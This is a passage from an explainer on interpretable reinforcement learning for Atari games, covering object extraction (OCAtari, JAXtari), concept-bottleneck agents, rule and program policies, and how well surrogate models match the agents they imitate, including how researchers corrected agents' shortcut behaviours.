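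The vision method filters the screen by colour and by the area where an object can appear. In Pong the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the displayed score, but it appears only between the white lines. This method finds only what is visible in one frame, so it misses objects that are blinking or hidden behind others.

The memory method reads the console's 128 bytes of memory. To find out what each byte stores, the researchers recorded games with the vision method and calculated which bytes varied with which objects. They also changed single bytes and watched the effect on screen. The bytes often need decoding. Kangaroo, for example, stores the player's height as a category code. The memory method is about 50 times faster than the vision method and keeps track of blinking objects.

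The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of listed objects that are really there) and recall $R$ (the share of real objects that are on the list):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If nine of the ten objects in the list are real and no real object is missing, then $P = 0.9$, $R = 1$ and $F_1$ is about 0.95. The table compares the memory method with SPACE and SPOC, two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels.

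| Game | SPACE | SPOC | Console memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.7% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4% | 90.5% | 87.4% |
| Tennis | 3.6% | 40.2% | 99.3% |
| Average of seven games | 31.5% | 77.3% | 93.9% |

The scores for the memory method measure its agreement with the vision method, counting an object as found if the two methods place it within five pixels of each other. Some results scored as errors are therefore correct. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the memory method loses precision for listing ghosts that are still there but have blinked off the screen.

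A more serious gap is that the memory doesn't contain the mazes of games like Ms. Pac-Man, so the list includes the ghosts but leaves out the walls. Even so, PPO agents given only the positions of moving objects did at least as well as pixel agents in the eight games tested.

### Games rewritten around their objects

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library that runs on graphics processors. (Some papers spell the name JAXAtari. Maier and colleagues' JAXTARI is a different program, one of their differentiable consoles.) Object positions are ordinary variables in the rewritten games, so nobody has to decode them. Experimenters can also change parts of a game that HackAtari can't, such as the ladder positions in Kangaroo, which the console's memory doesn't store.

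The games also run much faster. On one graphics processor, a PPO agent completes 100 million steps in under an hour with pixels as input and in under 17 minutes with object lists.

JAXtari's games are copies, and Maier and colleagues point out that the software cannot run the original cartridges. Learning curves for pixel agents resemble those in the originals, but small differences in timing and collisions remain, and the researchers don't expect an agent trained on one version to play the other. A shortcut found in a JAXtari game therefore needs to be checked in the original before anyone attributes it to agents trained there.

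PPO agents tested on 15 of the games performed worse on most of the altered versions, including simplified ones. This extends the earlier HackAtari results to more kinds of change, though with only three training runs per game.

### From objects to actions

Successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots) put two layers of named quantities between the screen and the action. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the sequence as

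$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t$$

where $s_t$ is the recent frames, $\Omega_t$ the objects, $\Gamma_t$ the relations between them and $a_t$ the action. With invented numbers for Pong, the steps are:

1. **Objects.** The extractor lists the ball at column 90, row 80, and the agent's paddle at column 140, row 100. One step earlier the ball was at column 86, row 76. Rows count from the top.
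2. **Relations.** Fixed functions turn the list into quantities such as distance and speed. The ball is 20 rows above the paddle and moves four columns right and four rows down per step, a speed of about 5.7 pixels.
3. **A neural policy.** A small network with two layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from these numbers, using PPO.
4. **A decision tree.** An algorithm called VIPER copies the network into a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball more than five rows above the paddle?". The tree plays the game, the network labels each state with the action it would have chosen, and VIPER fits a new tree to all the labelled states so far. States where a wrong action would be costly count for more.

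The tree then plays in place of the network. In one Skiing state, the tree chose "right" because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

The relations matter because a tree of this kind compares one number at a time with a threshold. Suppose the rule is to press "up" whenever the ball is above the paddle, and each can be at any of ten heights. A tree that tests the difference in height needs two leaves, but one that can test only the separate heights needs at least 19. Without the relations, the tree agents did worse in six of nine games. The neural versions did noticeably worse only in Seaquest, since a network can calculate differences itself.

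### Scores against pixel agents

The researchers compared SCoBots, which used OCAtari's object lists, with PPO agents that play from pixels, over three training runs per game. For "guided" SCoBots, a person removed unneeded concepts and sometimes added rewards. The table also includes pixel agents in an older version of the games, without sticky actions and with rewards clipped during training.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Pixel agent | Pixel agent, older version | Person |
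|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.3 |

The unguided SCoBots matched or beat the pixel agents from the same version in every game here. However, those pixel agents are weak baselines in Asterix and Kangaroo, where pixel agents trained with the same method scored about 5 and 17 times as much, respectively, in the older version. The paper gives no SCoBot scores for the older version, so it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from using objects and how much from a training set-up that suits pixel agents badly.

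SCoBots also had nearly perfect object detection. To simulate worse detection, the researchers dropped 5% of the objects and added random errors to object positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels. Neural agents trained on the resulting object lists did about as well as those trained without the errors in every game except Kangaroo.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-known result from SCoBots began with a decision tree for Pong. In one state, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This makes sense because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely. Their heights had a 99.6% correlation over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide than the ball itself.

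The researchers then tested agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. Both the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to about the level of random play.

Hiding the opponent is an ambiguous test by itself. A pixel agent sees an unfamiliar screen, and SCoBots fill in zeros for a missing object, so the tree receives a meaningless distance. HackAtari's frozen-opponent test, which pixel agents also failed, is better evidence because the opponent stays visible.

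To correct the SCoBots, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again, so the new agents could not use the opponent's position. They scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, slightly more than before, and could also play when the opponent was hidden.

Removing the opponent from the agent's inputs is a more complete repair than a heatmap allows, because the researchers could identify the unwanted input by name and be sure it was gone. But it also stops the agent from using the opponent's position for legitimate purposes, such as aiming away from it. This matters little in Pong, where a steep shot usually beats the built-in opponent wherever it stands.

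Named concepts also make it easier to write extra rewards. To stop the Kangaroo agents from punching monkeys for points, the researchers rewarded movement along the route to the joey, and the guided agents completed the level every time. Designers can still choose the wrong reward, however. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

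### Learned vision, rules and programs

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built a SCoBot that starts from pixels. A version of the SPACE network finds the objects, a simple algorithm sorts them into classes and tracks them between frames, and PPO trains a network on the relations. ECLAIRE then turns this network into if-then rules that vote on the action. The table shows the average score over five games at each stage, using the settings that gave the best final result.

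| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel agent | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Network, OCAtari objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, OCAtari objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, the learned vision causes nearly all the loss, and the rules make it worse. In Pong, the procedure does well only with the right settings, and it scored −7.6 with a longer list of concepts. In Skiing, the vision system labelled many trees as the player, and the researchers didn't train an agent on its output.

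*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) introduces INSIGHT, which uses the reward to improve its vision system as well as its policy. INSIGHT learns equations over object coordinates, and it outperformed earlier symbolic methods on nine Atari games. The paper attributes the gain to more accurate coordinates for the objects that matter to the policy. A language model then describes the equations in words, but nobody has measured whether the descriptions are right.

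Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that a language model asked to explain equations mostly repeats prior knowledge of the game.

The INTERPRETER method copies a trained network into a short Python program. Its decision trees can test the difference between any two features, so nobody has to define distances in advance. Programs of 64 nodes matched or beat the network in six of eight Atari games, but none of this size matched the network in Tennis. Trees that tested only single coordinates fell far short of the network in every game. Since the output is ordinary code, a person can edit a rule and rerun the program.

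Other agents use policies written as logical rules, such as "move up if the ball is above the paddle and approaching". According to the JAXtari paper, NUDGE (2023) learns logical rules over the extracted objects, BlendRL (2025) combines a neural policy with a symbolic one, and Kintsugi (2026) repairs faulty policies by editing a set of executable rules.

### Surrogates and agreement scores

A tree or program can be the agent, or it can be a simpler model of an agent that remains a neural network. Saulières counts 54 works that learn an interpretable policy directly and 34 that train a surrogate, an interpretable model that imitates an opaque policy. VIPER and INTERPRETER are in the surrogate group because both start from a network. If the tree chooses the actions, its tests are the reasons for them, even where it copied the network badly, but if the network still chooses them, the tree is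 a hypothesis about the network.

SILVER, a framework from 2025, fits surrogates with the help of Shapley values, the feature contributions that SHAP calculates. The original version handled only simple tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner:

1. A convolutional network reduces the screen to 16 numbers, and the agent learns to act on them.
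2. For each state from 1,000 games, the method calculates the Shapley value of each number.
3. It groups these sets of values into as many clusters as there are actions, and finds one state on the boundary between each pair of clusters.
4. It asks the agent which action it would take in each boundary state, and fits a decision tree or a regression to the answers.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of actions, so the surrogate learns the whole policy from 36 states. A further problem is that the linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds down, so a result of 6.37 becomes action 6, even though the actions are numbered in an arbitrary order.

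Researchers often judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(s) = \pi_{\text{agent}}(s)\}$$

$\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise. Qian and Zhao's logistic regression agreed with the PPO agent in 82.9% of Ms. Pac-Man states but played badly. Their tree agreed with the DQN agent in only 54.7% of Road Runner states but scored higher than the agent.

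A surrogate with higher fidelity can play worse because most moments in a game don't matter. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 frames of Pong affect the score. A surrogate that matches the agent only on the other 900 has 90% fidelity but loses every point. One that matches the agent on the 100 important frames and half of the others has 55% fidelity but plays as well as the agent.

High fidelity also doesn't show that the surrogate relies on the same features as the network. A tree that follows the ball would agree closely with a network that follows the opponent's paddle, because the ball and paddle are almost always at the same height. The difference would appear only when the heights differ, such as when the opponent stands still. Maier and colleagues make a similar objection to a different surrogate, whose fidelity shows agreement with another black box and not with a known mechanism. An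 agreement score is therefore evidence about behaviour in the states tested, and is more informative if those states include altered games.

### Missing concepts, leaks and large trees

People have to choose the concepts these agents use. For SCoBots, the researchers chose a different set for each game, and their choices sometimes lowered the score, as in Boxing. If a concept isn't listed, the agent can't use it and the explanation can't include it. This protects against shortcuts such as relying on background scenery, but it can also make a game unplayable if the missing concept is the maze. BlendRL adds a neural policy for situations that the named concepts don't cover, but people can't read that policy.

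A concept's value can also encode information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose a learned detector outputs the ball's height as 80.0 when the opponent is near the top and 80.3 when it is near the bottom. Both values are accurate to the pixel, but a later rule could use the decimals to locate the opponent. SCoBots avoid this problem because the reward never trains their object extractor. INSIGHT's reward does train its vision system, so the problem could in principle occur there. One could test for this by rounding the coordinates and seeing whether the score falls. Rounding would not have helped in Pong, where the opponent's true height revealed the ball's height without any detector error.

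A decision tree can be transparent without being readable. Kohler and colleagues criticize methods that return too many rules for a person to follow, and limit the size of their own programs for this reason. A balanced tree with 32 leaves takes only five tests per decision, but understanding the whole policy means reading all 32 branches. Kohler and colleagues measure readability by how fast the program runs (79 microseconds per action, against 466 for the network), but asking people would be a much better measure.

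A small decision tree isn't necessarily easy to understand. One of Qian and Zhao's trees reaches a decision in three tests, but the first is whether "Feature 12" is at most 14,173.283, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that their features have no explicit meaning. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out which action the tree would choose, but a person can do this perfectly by comparing numbers, without knowing what the numbers stand for.
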